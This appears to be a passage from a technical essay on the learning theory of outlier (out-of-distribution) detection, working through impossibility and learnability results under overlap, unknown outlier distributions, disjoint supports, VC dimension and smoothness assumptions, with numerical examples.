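Garov and Chaudhuri remark that a learner who knows α can succeed on some domain spaces with overlap. Bell curves with an unknown location are an example. For every real number θ, let the domain space contain the pair P = N(θ, 1) and Q = N(θ + 2, 1), with one known α throughout. Let the hypothesis space consist of all rules that accept inputs up to some threshold. The learner averages its n training inputs to get an estimate θ̂ and returns the threshold

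θ̂ + 1 + ½ · ln((1 − α)/α)

This threshold differs from the best one by θ̂ − θ, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so its average absolute value is 0.80/√n. The normal density never exceeds 0.40, so moving the threshold by a distance d changes each error rate, and hence the risk, by at most 0.40 · d. The expected excess risk is therefore at most 0.32/√n. This bound is the same for every θ, so detection is uniformly learnable on this domain space, even though the outliers overlap the training distribution in every domain.

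The excess risk shrinks faster than the bound because the risk is nearly flat around its minimum. At α = 1/2, the excess is roughly 0.12/n, or about 0.001 with 100 training inputs. The total risk stays just above 0.159 however large the sample is.

If the learner does not know α, the same family becomes unlearnable, even if the learner knows θ. The worst-case excess risk is then at least (1 − TV)/2, or 0.159, for any sample size. The threshold θ + 1 keeps the excess below 0.159 for every α strictly between 0 and 1, and no method can guarantee a smaller bound.

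Knowing α even roughly helps a great deal. If θ is zero and the engineer knows only that at most one input in ten is an outlier, a threshold of 2.54 keeps the excess risk below 0.006 for every α from 0 to 0.1. But this detector misses 71% of outliers. Its excess risk is small because rare outliers contribute little to the risk, so an engineer who mainly cares about catching them would need to weight misses more heavily in the risk.

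A batch of unlabelled test inputs could also provide an estimate of α, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. In the bell-curve family, the mean of the test inputs is θ + 2α, so half the difference between the test average and the training average estimates α. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error is between 0.02 and 0.03. This calculation requires knowing that the means of the training distribution and Q are exactly 2 apart, and people who build real detectors seldom know Q that precisely.

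### Why the theorem for rankings needs another cause

The AUC does not depend on the share of outliers, so adding every other outlier share to a domain space never changes whether detection is learnable under the AUC, as Fang and colleagues prove. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that one can also compute the AUC by varying a detector's threshold, plotting the fraction of outliers it catches against its false-alarm rate, and taking the area under the curve.

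In the bell-curve family, the best ranking puts smaller numbers first, whatever θ and α are, so a learner can return it without any data. The ranking's AUC is the probability that a random ordinary input is smaller than a random outlier, which is Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921. With α unknown, the family is therefore learnable under the AUC but not under the detection risk, because setting a threshold requires information that ranking does not.

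Overlap does limit the AUC in absolute terms. Let u be a detector's false-alarm rate. Its error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, so it catches at most a fraction u + TV of the outliers, and never more than all of them. The area under this limit is

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ · TV² = 1 − ½ · (1 − TV)²

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the bound in this way and credits it to Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), who used it to argue that machine-written text becomes undetectable as it comes to resemble human writing. With a TV of 0.1, no detector's AUC can exceed 0.595. Earlier, *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve* (Shapiro, 1999) derived upper and lower bounds on the AUC for deciding between two hypotheses.

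A detector based on the ratio of the two densities does not always attain the bound, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that it does. For the bell curves, TV is 0.683 and the bound is 0.950, but the best AUC is 0.921. To attain the bound, the detector must achieve the smallest possible sum of error rates at every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 − TV, but for the bell curves it does so at only one threshold. It does attain the bound if, for example, P is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5, in which case both the bound and the best AUC are 0.875. The best AUC is never below (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.841 for the bell curves.

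The limits on risk and AUC apply to decisions about single inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that if several texts are known to come from the same source, the total variation distance between the joint distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, unless the two sources are identical. With bell curves at even odds, averaging four independent inputs from one source lowers the Bayes error from 0.159 to 0.023, and averaging nine lowers it to 0.001. A social-media account with many posts may therefore be easy to classify even when each post is ambiguous.

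Like the Bayes error, the AUC bound applies to an oracle, so it cannot explain why ranking is unlearnable. Learnability under the AUC compares the learner with the best available ranking, whose own AUC already reflects the overlap. Since α is also irrelevant, the remaining cause is that the learner does not know Q. Ranking smaller numbers first gives an AUC of 0.921 if the outliers come from N(θ + 2, 1) but 0.079 if they come from N(θ − 2, 1), and the training sample would look the same in both cases.

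## What follows from letting the outlier distribution be the worst one?

An engineer who knows the centre θ of the training distribution, but not which side the outliers are on, can rank inputs by their distance from θ. This ranking has an AUC of 0.855 against both N(θ + 2, 1) and N(θ − 2, 1). An engineer who also knows the side can reach 0.921. No ranking has an AUC above 0.855 against both, because the average of a ranking's AUCs against the two sides equals its AUC against an even mixture of them, and distance from θ is the best ranking against that mixture. Not knowing Q therefore lowers the best guaranteed AUC by 0.066 here. With other families of outlier distributions, it can make the best detector no better than guessing.

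### One detector for many outlier distributions

The impossibility theorems rule out only a single detector that is good for every outlier distribution in a family, so each distribution may still have a good detector of its own. For example, if every Q in the family is at a total variation distance of 0.99 from P, someone who knows Q can always build a detector whose two error rates add up to 0.01.

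The difference is the order of the quantifiers: "for every Q there is a detector" versus "there is a detector such that for every Q". Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability fixes the algorithm and its error bound ε(n) before the domain. Unlike a single detector, an algorithm can return a different detector for each sample, but this helps only with an unknown P, not with an unknown Q.

For a fixed P and sample size, let ρ(x) be the probability, over all the samples the learner might draw, that the detector it returns rejects x. The learner's expected false-alarm rate is the average of ρ under P. Its expected detection rate, which is one minus its expected miss rate, is the average of ρ under Q. Because the sample comes from P alone, ρ is the same for every Q. The learner therefore has the same expected error rates as a single randomized detector, fixed before Q is chosen, that rejects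 each x with probability ρ(x). The excess risk compares this detector with the best detector for the actual Q, which is chosen with knowledge of Q and so varies by domain.

### Outliers with the same scores as ordinary inputs

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved an impossibility result of this kind before Fang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues let the detector use the exact density of P, so the result does not depend on estimation error. The detector scores each input and uses only that score to decide whether to reject it.

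The proposition requires only that some set of score values has positive probability under P and that each score in the set is given to more than one input. Some outlier distribution Q, different from P, then makes the detection rate equal the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC is 0.5, so the detector does no better against Q than one that ignores its input and rejects at random.

The proof builds Q from P by moving probability among inputs that have the same score. For each score value in the set, it takes a group A of inputs with that score whose conditional probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It multiplies the density on A by a factor λ below 1, then rescales so that the score value keeps its total probability. Q differs from P because it gives A less probability. But the score has the same distribution under both, so any rule based on it rejects the same share of each.

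The condition excludes scores that give every input a different value, because matching the distribution of such a score would force Q to equal P. Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing a score to a projection. A score reduces a high-dimensional input to one number, so two different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores.

They illustrate this with a standard normal distribution P in the plane and a detector that uses the log density of P as its score. The density depends only on the distance from the origin. One of their outlier distributions moves every point to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. Outliers and ordinary inputs then have the same distribution of scores, even though rejecting every point on the diagonal would separate the two without error. A test of whether an input is typical of P also fails on these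 outliers if it uses only the log density.

The total variation distance in this example is 1, so the densities of P and Q do not overlap and the Bayes error is zero. The failure comes entirely from the choice of score. Every score that meets the condition fails on some outlier distribution, but another score may detect that distribution easily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score loses power against some outliers, and that any analysis of a detector must specify the family of outlier distributions that matter.

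### When the outliers hardly differ from P

The general proof is weaker than the example suggests, because it allows Q to be almost identical to P. Suppose A is the right-hand half of each circle around the origin and λ is 0.99. Then the right half-plane has probability 0.4975 under Q and 0.5 under P, and the total variation distance is 0.0025. The detector does no better than chance, but even an oracle would do only slightly better.

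A simpler argument has the same weakness. Take any detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and let Q be P conditioned on acceptance. The detector never flags an input from Q, so its miss rate is 100%, which is worse than rejecting 5% of inputs at random. But the distance between P and Q is only 0.05, so even a detector designed with full knowledge of Q would have a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 0.95.

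We can choose a more distant Q by conditioning P on a small part of the accepted region. If that part has a probability of 1% under P, the detector still misses every outlier, while an oracle that rejects exactly that part has a false-alarm rate of 1% and no misses. The detector therefore fails even though good detection is possible. But Q still depends on the detector, and one might still hope that a better or randomized detector would leave no such gap.

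### Cutting the training distribution into cells

That hope fails even for a short list of outlier distributions fixed in advance. Divide the inputs into m cells that are equally probable under P, and let Qᵢ be P restricted to cell i and rescaled to have total probability one. Each Qᵢ is far from P, with a total variation distance of 1 − 1/m. An oracle that knows i rejects cell i and accepts everything else. It detects every outlier but also rejects a fraction 1/m of ordinary inputs, so at α = 1/2 its risk is 1/(2m), which is the Bayes error.

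The average of the m outlier distributions is P itself:

(Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_m) / m = P

For any detector, the average of its detection rates against Q₁ to Q_m is therefore its rejection rate on P, which is its false-alarm rate. At least one of the detection rates is no higher than this average. Every detector thus does no better than chance against at least one of the outlier distributions, and at α = 1/2 its risk there is at least one half. (With cells of unequal probability, a weighted average works in the same way.)

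| Number of cells m | Distance of each Qᵢ from P | Oracle's risk at α = 1/2 | Best guaranteed risk | Oracle's AUC | Best guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

With two cells of one image each, this is the example behind the total-space theorem for the AUC. With a hundred cells, it isolates the effect of not knowing Q. The Bayes error is only 0.005, but the worst-case excess risk is at least 0.495, even if the detector's designer knows P exactly, knows that α is one half, and has the list of all hundred outlier distributions. For a single pair at a distance of 0.99, the lower bound on the excess risk from not knowing α was only 0.005.

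The detector also does badly on most cells, not only the worst one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, its detection rates average 5% across the hundred distributions, so it can catch half or more of the outliers for at most ten distributions. For example, if it rejected everything in five cells, it would catch every outlier from those five but none from the other ninety-five.

Letting the sample size depend on the domain does not help. In the non-uniform learnability that Garov and Chaudhuri define, the learner may draw any number of examples before it stops, but they all come from P. It still outputs one function ρ for all hundred cases, whatever its stopping rule, so the same averaging applies.

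An engineer could fairly object that a detector should not flag these outliers. Suppose the cells are the ten digits, in equal proportions, so that one of the outlier distributions produces only sevens. Each seven is an image that P also produces, and a digit classifier would classify it correctly. No single seven is suspicious, though a long run of them would be.

Requiring every outlier distribution to be far from P would not be enough, though, because distributions that are each far from P can still be collectively close to it. This is true of the cells, whose individual distances from P can be made as close to 1 as one likes.

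### Distance to the mixtures

An old theorem of statistics makes this exact. Charles Kraft published it in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, state it for any two families of distributions. With only P on one side and a family of outlier distributions on the other, it becomes

sup over detectors of inf over Q ( Q(rejects) − P(rejects) ) = inf over mixtures Q̄ of TV(P, Q̄)

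The left-hand side is the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any detector can guarantee against every distribution in the family. The mixtures on the right are weighted averages of finitely many members of the family, and the set of all such mixtures is the family's convex hull. The theorem allows randomized detectors and requires P and every Q to have densities with respect to a common reference measure.

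No detector can guarantee more than the right-hand side. A detector's gap against a mixture is the weighted average of its gaps against the members, so its smallest gap cannot exceed its gap against any mixture, which cannot exceed the total variation distance between the training distribution and that mixture. Showing that some detector achieves this bound is harder. The gap is linear in each of the detector and the outlier distribution, so a minimax theorem allows the order in which they are chosen to be exchanged, given suitable compactness. Therefore, if every mixture of the outlier distributions has a good detector of its own, a single detector is good for the whole family.

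For the cells, the even mixture equals P, so the distance is zero and no detector can guarantee anything better than chance. For the bell curves with an unknown side, the even mixture is the nearest to P, at a distance of 0.57, compared with 0.68 when the side is known. The best detector rejects everything more than 1.34 from the centre. It catches 74.4% of the outliers, whichever side they are on, with a false-alarm rate of 17.9%.

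The rectangle example from learning theory is at the other extreme. Every outlier distribution lies outside the rectangle that contains P, so every mixture of them does too, and the distance from P to the mixtures is 1 however many outlier distributions there are. A family can be very large without being hard if one region contains most of P and little of any Q.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also states the theorem, but with a distance of 2ε where Larsson and colleagues have ε. The extra factor of two is inconsistent with that work's definition of total variation distance. With a single outlier distribution, such as the letters in the three-shape example, the best gap is the full distance, 0.8, not half of it.

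The formula can fail without the condition about the reference measure. Larsson and colleagues give an example from Aad van der Vaart that carries over to detection. Let P be uniform from 0 to 1, and let each outlier distribution always produce one particular number from that interval. A mixture of finitely many such distributions puts all its probability on finitely many points, to which P gives probability zero, so its distance from P is 1. The formula would therefore imply that a perfect detector exists. But a detector that rejects x with probability r(x) has a detection rate of r(x) against the outlier x, and its false-alarm rate is the average of r. The lowest value of r cannot exceed the average, so the best guaranteed gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is zero.

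No single reference measure of the required kind gives a density to all of these one-point distributions. Larsson and colleagues make the theorem hold for all families by adding certain limits of mixtures to the convex hull. A limit is included if every possible detector's rejection rate under the mixtures converges to its rejection rate under the limit. Some of these limits are only finitely additive, meaning their probabilities add up correctly for finitely many disjoint events but perhaps not for infinitely many. This complication does not arise for digital images, because there are finitely many of them, so counting can serve as the common reference measure.

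### When nobody chooses the worst case

Garov and Chaudhuri object that worst-case analysis assumes the environment picks the domain as an opponent would, which doesn't happen when people evaluate detectors in practice. They suggest that benchmarks may contain "average-case" problems, and that a theory of average risk might give more positive results.

Some detectors do face an adversary. In *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) model detection as a zero-sum game, with intrusion detection, authentication and spam in mind. They show that choosing a strategy is a substantial problem even when the learner knows P exactly. The learner picks a rejection probability for each input, subject to a limit δ on the false-alarm rate, and the adversary then picks Q to evade it. An unrestricted adversary can always send the input that the learner is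 least likely to reject. The false-alarm rate is the average rejection probability under P, so at least one input is rejected with probability at most δ. The best detection rate the learner can guarantee is therefore δ, which it achieves by rejecting every input with probability δ. If a deterministic detector accepts even one input, the adversary can send that input every time and never be detected.

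A camera pointed at an unfamiliar road has no opponent of this sort. Suppose, then, that Q is random, and that the engineer has a prior, a probability distribution over the possible outlier distributions. The miss rate is linear in Q. Its average over the prior is therefore the miss rate against one distribution Q̄, the average outlier distribution, and the average risk of a detector h is

(1 − α) · P(h rejects) + α · Q̄(h accepts)

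This is the oracle's problem of telling two known distributions apart, with Q̄ in place of Q, so the lowest average risk is the Bayes error for P and Q̄.

Averaging over a prior helps only if the prior carries information about where the outliers come from. If each of the hundred cells is equally likely to be the source, Q̄ is P, and detection is no more possible on average than in the worst case. If one cell has a prior probability of one half and the others share the rest equally, rejecting that cell catches half of all outliers on average, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The Kraft–Le Cam theorem can also be read in terms of priors, since each mixture of outlier distributions corresponds to a prior. The best gap that a detector can guarantee is the best average gap under the least favourable prior, or the limit of such gaps if no least favourable prior exists.

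### What an average outlier assumes

Many detectors already rely on an assumption about Q̄. The traditional method estimates the density of P and rejects inputs where it is low. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated", which leads to the same rule. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that the best detector thresholds the ratio of the outlier density to the density of P. This is equivalent to thresholding the density of P only if the outlier density is constant wherever P has support. They write that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption implicitly. When the outliers are far from uniform and overlap P substantially, methods that rely on it can do arbitrarily badly.

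Suppose P is N(0, 1), the average outlier distribution is uniform from −10 to 10, and α is one half. The best detector then accepts numbers within 2.04 of zero. Its false-alarm rate is 4.2% and its average miss rate is 20.4%. If the outliers come from N(2, 1), it misses 52% of them, and if they cluster tightly around zero, it misses nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues found a related effect with images. They used the output distribution of Glow, a generative network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, as P, so they knew its density exactly. They then trained a smaller network of the same type on 40,000 of Glow's images, stopping early so that its estimate of the density was poor. With photographs of celebrities as outliers, scoring by the true density gave an AUC of 0.96, and scoring by the poor estimate gave 0.98. The best score depends on the densities of both P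 and the outliers, so an error in the density of P can by chance bring the score closer to the right ratio.

A more informative prior can come from the training classes. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, use a model in which any new input may belong to an unseen class. In the simplest version, every class is a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the class means are drawn from a broader normal distribution. Averaging over all possible new classes gives a single broad normal distribution, which serves as Q̄. The model compares the density of Q̄ at an input with the densities of the known classes. A popular detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance score, compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the centre of all the training data. Linderman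 and colleagues prove that this score approximates the model's comparison when each class has many examples and the class means are spread much more widely than the examples within each class.

The training data now carry some information about the outliers, because each known class is an example of what a class can look like. They do so only if new classes come from the same population as the old ones. That may be a fair approximation for a digit reader that receives letters, since digits and letters are both handwritten characters, but it is much less plausible for images from a broken scanner. The model also needs an outlier share, which it gets from a parameter that sets how likely a new class is. The engineer has to choose or tune that parameter.

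If the engineer has a prior over Q but no information about α, the overlap lemma applies to the pair (P, Q̄), so not knowing α again prevents learning under the detection risk.

A detector with a good average miss rate can also fail completely in some deployments. In the numerical case above, the average outlier distribution could be uniform because every outlier in a given deployment is the same number, drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 for each deployment. The detector's average miss rate is still 20.4%, but it misses every outlier in about one deployment in five and none in the others. An engineer responsible for only one deployment may therefore care more about the worst case than about the average.

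Engineers can also use partial knowledge of Q without committing to a full prior. Suppose an engineer knows only that at least half of the outliers fall in ten particular cells of the hundred. Rejecting those ten cells guarantees a detection rate of at least 50% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, a gap of 0.4. No detector can guarantee a larger gap, because half of the outliers might be spread evenly over the ten cells and half over the other ninety, which puts Q at a distance of exactly 0.4 from P.

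## Does detection become learnable when the supports are disjoint?

If no input can come from both P and Q, the rule that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors, so the Bayes error is zero. This holds for every outlier share α and every outlier distribution outside that support, so an engineer who knew the support would have nothing left to learn. *GradPCA* (2025) uses the support of P to define outliers, because a detector's practical purpose is to find inputs on which a model is likely to fail.

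However, the engineer has only a finite sample from P and must guess where its support ends. Fang and colleagues proved that this can make detection unlearnable even when the supports are disjoint. Overlap therefore isn't necessary for failure, though it is sufficient if the hypothesis space is rich enough.

### Detectors that are too simple

Fang and colleagues call the set of all domains with disjoint supports the separate space. They prove that detection is not learnable there under the detection risk if the hypothesis space has finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by at least one detector, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

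Intervals on a line meet all three. Suppose P produces 1 and 3 half the time each, and Q always produces 2. An interval that accepts both 1 and 3 also accepts 2, so it misses every outlier. Rejecting 2 means also rejecting 1 or 3, which makes the false-alarm rate at least one half. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. This is zero at both ends of the range and positive in between, so the linear condition fails, as it does with overlap. Twice the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least 1 for every interval, so the learner's average false-alarm rate or its average miss rate is at least 1/3, whatever the sample size.

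The same argument works in general. If the VC dimension is finite, the detectors cannot divide a large set of points in every possible way. Take m points that some detector accepts together, with m large enough that no detector accepts a certain non-empty group A and rejects the rest. Let P be uniform on A, and let Q always produce the same one of the other points. Every detector is wrong about at least one of the m points, so the learner's error probabilities at these points add up to at least 1. So either its false-alarm rate is at least 1/m, or its miss rate is at least 1/m for some choice of Q.

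Detection fails here because the hypothesis space contains only intervals, and the perfect detector, which accepts 1 and 3 but rejects 2, is not an interval. Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the AUC, where the VC dimension d describes the comparisons between inputs that the ranking functions can make. If for each input some ranking function puts it below all others, detection is unlearnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7).

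### Finite input spaces

With finitely many possible inputs, a learner can memorize its sample, accepting the inputs in it and rejecting all others. It never misses an outlier, because the supports are disjoint. An input with probability p is absent from a sample of size n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p · e^(−pn) to the expected false-alarm rate, which is never more than 1/(en). With N possible inputs, the expected false-alarm rate is at most N/(en), which tends to zero as n grows.

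Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, a suitable architecture makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the input space is finite. If it is finite, any larger network of the same kind also works. They present this as theoretical support for detectors that use softmax confidence or the energy score.

Every digital image format meets the condition. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. But the bound for the memorizing learner gives no useful guarantee until the sample contains roughly that many images.

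The network would also have to be too large to build. Fang and colleagues show that, with one ordinary class and a finite input space, detection in the separate space is learnable only if the hypothesis space contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. There are 2^N rules on N inputs, so the network's weights would have to take up about N bits, or 10⁷³⁹⁸. By the same theorem, detection in the separate space is unlearnable for any network that someone could build.

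### Allowing every rule and any sample size

Garov and Chaudhuri remove both restrictions on the learner. It may return any set of inputs as its accepted region and draw any number of examples, provided that it eventually stops. They prove that detection in the separate space is still not learnable, even non-uniformly.

Suppose the learner runs on the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. It stops with probability 1, so for some number M it almost always stops within M draws. Now let P_y be the same distribution, but with a gap of width w cut out around a point y in the interval and the gap's probability moved to the number 3. If the outliers always equal y, the supports are disjoint, because y lies inside the gap.

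A sample of M points from P_y differs from a uniform sample only if one of the uniform draws falls in the gap. This happens with probability at most M · w, which is negligible if the gap is narrow enough. The learner therefore returns almost the same detector for P_y as for the uniform distribution.

Let λ be the learner's worst expected risk over all domains, and let p(y) be the probability that its detector accepts y. On the domain with outliers at y, the risk is at least α · p(y), up to a negligible error, so p(y) is at most λ/α. This holds for every y, so the detector accepts at most a fraction λ/α of the interval on average. Its false-alarm rate on the uniform distribution is then at least 1 − λ/α, which gives

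λ ≥ (1 − α) · (1 − λ/α), and hence λ ≥ α(1 − α)

At α = 1/2, for example, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below 0.25.

The same construction gives a stronger bound if one counts both kinds of error on P_y. Let p̄ be the average of p(y) over the interval. The false-alarm rate is close to 1 − p̄, so the average risk over all positions of the outlier is close to

α · p̄ + (1 − α) · (1 − p̄)

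This is a weighted average of α and 1 − α, so it is never below the smaller of the two, which is the risk of the better constant rule. If we assume only that the supports are disjoint, no learner can guarantee a lower risk than this rule, which ignores its input.

Garov and Chaudhuri note that a modified construction uses only distributions with densities, so having a density is not enough to make detection learnable.

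### Converging without knowing when to stop

On each fixed domain, though, a simple method converges. It accepts every point within a distance r of some training input, where r shrinks slowly as the sample grows. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) attributes this estimator of an unknown set to Devroye and Wise (1980) and describes it as universally consistent. If the supports are disjoint, every point in the support of Q is a positive distance from the support of P, so the accepted region eventually excludes nearly all outliers. It also covers nearly all of P's probability mass if r shrinks slowly enough.

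This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because non-uniform learnability requires the learner to stop and deliver a detector with a stated accuracy. In the construction above, the balls expose the gap around y only once they are smaller than the gap and the sample is dense enough. The width of the gap is unknown, so the learner can never determine whether it has drawn enough examples.

### A counterexample with VC dimension one

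The theorem also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They proposed that detection is learnable if the hypothesis space is learnable in the supervised sense and contains, for each domain, a detector that is nearly best on both P and Q. Intervals fail the second requirement, as the example with 1, 2 and 3 shows.

Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is the set of rules that each accept every point on the line except one. (They write the interval from 0 to 1, but their training distributions also produce the number 3, which lies outside it.) No rule rejects two points, so the VC dimension is 1. When every outlier is at y, the rule that rejects only y is perfect. Yet the proof above applies to these domains, so no learner succeeds.

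Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, give a criterion that explains this. They study learners that receive examples only from inside an unknown set, which belongs to a known class of sets. The part of the data distribution inside the set corresponds to P, and the part outside it to Q. By a known theorem, which they trace to Gereb-Graus (1989), such a class is learnable if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its sets has finite VC dimension. The learner may return a set outside the original class.

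Intersections of lines with one missing point are lines with any finite number of missing points, and these have infinite VC dimension. Half-planes also fail. Their VC dimension is 3, but their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle. Axis-aligned rectangles pass because the intersection of two such rectangles is either a rectangle or empty.

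The requirements are stricter still if the learner must return a member of the original class. Ben-David and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which some learner's error always tends to zero, but even for a fixed target set, no single sample size guarantees a small error. They construct a second class of VC dimension 1 that is learnable non-uniformly, with a sample size that depends on the target set, but not uniformly.

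### No free lunch

Another theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri covers many domain spaces at once. They say that a domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some domain has one part in the support of P and the other part in the support of Q. Suppose the space shatters arbitrarily large sets and also allows any redistribution of probability within the supports. Then detection is not uniformly learnable, and no learner with a fixed sample size can guarantee an expected risk below

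min{ α, (1 − α)/2 }

For a sample of size n, take 3n points and choose 2n of them at random. Let P be uniform on those 2n points and Q uniform on the other n. After n draws, the learner has seen at most half of the ordinary points and cannot tell the rest from the outliers. Accepting all unseen points misses every outlier, which adds α to the risk. Rejecting them all rejects at least half of the ordinary points, which adds at least (1 − α)/2.

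For α up to 1/3, the bound equals α, which is the risk of accepting everything. For larger α, the bound has a factor of one half because the construction uses 2n ordinary points. With 100n points, the sample covers at most 1% of P, and the bound becomes the smaller of α and 0.99(1 − α). The sets can be arbitrarily large, so the bound again approaches the risk of the better constant rule.

### Accepting only what cannot be an outlier

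A learner has to know more about the domain space to succeed. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a general way to use such knowledge. The learner lists every domain in the space whose training distribution could have produced the sample, then accepts a point only if it lies outside the support of Q in all of these domains.

The true domain is on the list, so this detector never accepts an outlier. Its false-alarm rate depends on how much the domain space rules out. The separate space rules out almost nothing, so any point not in the sample could be an outlier, and the detector accepts only exact copies of its training inputs. In the textbook rectangle example, by contrast, it accepts every point in the smallest rectangle around the sample.

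A guaranteed miss rate of zero also lets the learner decide when to stop collecting examples. The learner cannot estimate its miss rate from ordinary inputs, but it can estimate its false-alarm rate by drawing fresh examples from P and counting how many the current detector rejects. If the false-alarm rate were above 1%, the detector would accept 300 fresh examples in a row less than 5% of the time. The learner can therefore keep enlarging its sample until the detector passes such a test, making the test stricter each time to allow for the repeated attempts. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is non-uniformly learnable whenever the detector's false-alarm rate tends to zero in every domain.

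### A known gap between the supports

Suppose the engineer knows that the supports of P and Q are more than a distance τ apart. Then no outlier lies within τ of a training input, so the learner can accept every input within τ of a training input.

If τ = 0.1 and the training inputs are points on a line at 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.90, the learner accepts everything from 0.02 to 0.41, from 0.48 to 0.68 and from 0.80 to 1.00. It accepts 0.40, which is 0.09 from the nearest training input, but rejects 0.45, which is 0.13 from the nearest, because P might consist of separate clusters with outliers between them. If P is uniform from 0 to 1, the false-alarm rate is 21%. A sixth training input at 0.45 would close the gap between 0.41 and 0.48 and reduce the rate to 14%.

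How large a sample is enough depends on how far P extends. If its support has diameter at most R in n dimensions, it lies within R of the first training input. Garov and Chaudhuri cover this region with M small cubes of diameter τ, where M is less than (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ. Once a cube contains a training input, the detector accepts the whole cube. Cubes with probability below ε/M contribute at most ε to the false-alarm rate altogether. The sample hits all the others with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is at least

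(M/ε) · ln(M/δ)

The published formula has ε in place of δ inside the logarithm. On the line, with R = 1 and τ = 0.1, there are 20 cells. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 12,000 examples are enough for every domain, so detection is uniformly learnable.

Without a bound on the diameter, detection is only non-uniformly learnable, because P could be spread evenly over a million clusters, each more than τ from the others, and any cluster the learner hasn't seen could belong to Q. The learner can still estimate how far P extends. After the first training input, it draws (2/ε) · ln(2/δ) more, or 738 in this example. It then takes the ball centered on the first input that just reaches the furthest of the others. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, this ball contains all but at most ε/2 of P's probability mass.

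The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, R is at most 28. Even with a gap of 5, the bound on M is about 10¹⁹⁵⁷, more than the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images in this format. This is the worst case, and far fewer examples are enough if P occupies few of the cubes.

Disjoint supports of digital images always have some gap between them, because two different images differ by at least one grey level in some pixel. But a ball around a training image with a radius smaller than one grey level contains only that image, so the learner is again just memorizing the training set. A useful gap must be at least comparable to the distances between ordinary inputs.

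### Smooth densities

Garov and Chaudhuri show that smoothness can replace the gap. They assume that the density of Q is Hölder continuous, so its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most C · r^γ, for known positive constants C and γ. If the supports are disjoint, the density of Q is zero on the support of P, so it is at most C · r^γ within a distance r of any training input. A detector that accepts only small regions around the training inputs will therefore miss few outliers.

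On the line with R = 1 and C = γ = 1, cells of width 0.005 keep the miss rate at or below 1%. With 400 such cells, the formula above now requires about 360,000 examples. Only a few outliers can come arbitrarily close to ordinary inputs in this case.

We can instead assume that the density of P is smooth. That density must then be low near any outlier, so the learner accepts only cells that contain enough training inputs. Under either assumption, detection is non-uniformly learnable in general, and uniformly learnable if the support of P has a known maximum diameter.

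Fang and colleagues obtain uniform learnability from a different condition on the densities. They fix a finite measure μ and require the even mixture of P and Q to have a density between 1/b and b on the support of μ. They also assume that some detector in the hypothesis space has zero risk in every domain. With one ordinary class, a finite VC dimension is then enough. With several classes, the Natarajan dimension, its multi-class counterpart, must be finite.

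The following learner shows why. Among the rules that accept the whole sample, it chooses one whose accepted region has the smallest μ-measure. If this rule has false-alarm rate ε, it leaves out at most εb/2 of the measure of the true region of ordinary inputs, because P has density at least 2/b there. The accepted region is no larger than the true region, so the part of it outside the true region also has measure at most εb/2. Q has density at most 2b on that part, so the miss rate is at most b²ε. The point-like outliers in the counterexample do not satisfy the density condition, because their density has no upper bound.

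Ben-David and colleagues report a related result by Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2026) that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable from positive examples under a mild smoothness condition.

### Convex supports

If the support of P is convex, it contains every point between any two training inputs. A learner can therefore accept the convex hull of its sample, the smallest convex set that contains it, without missing any outliers. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest training input, and detection is uniformly learnable.

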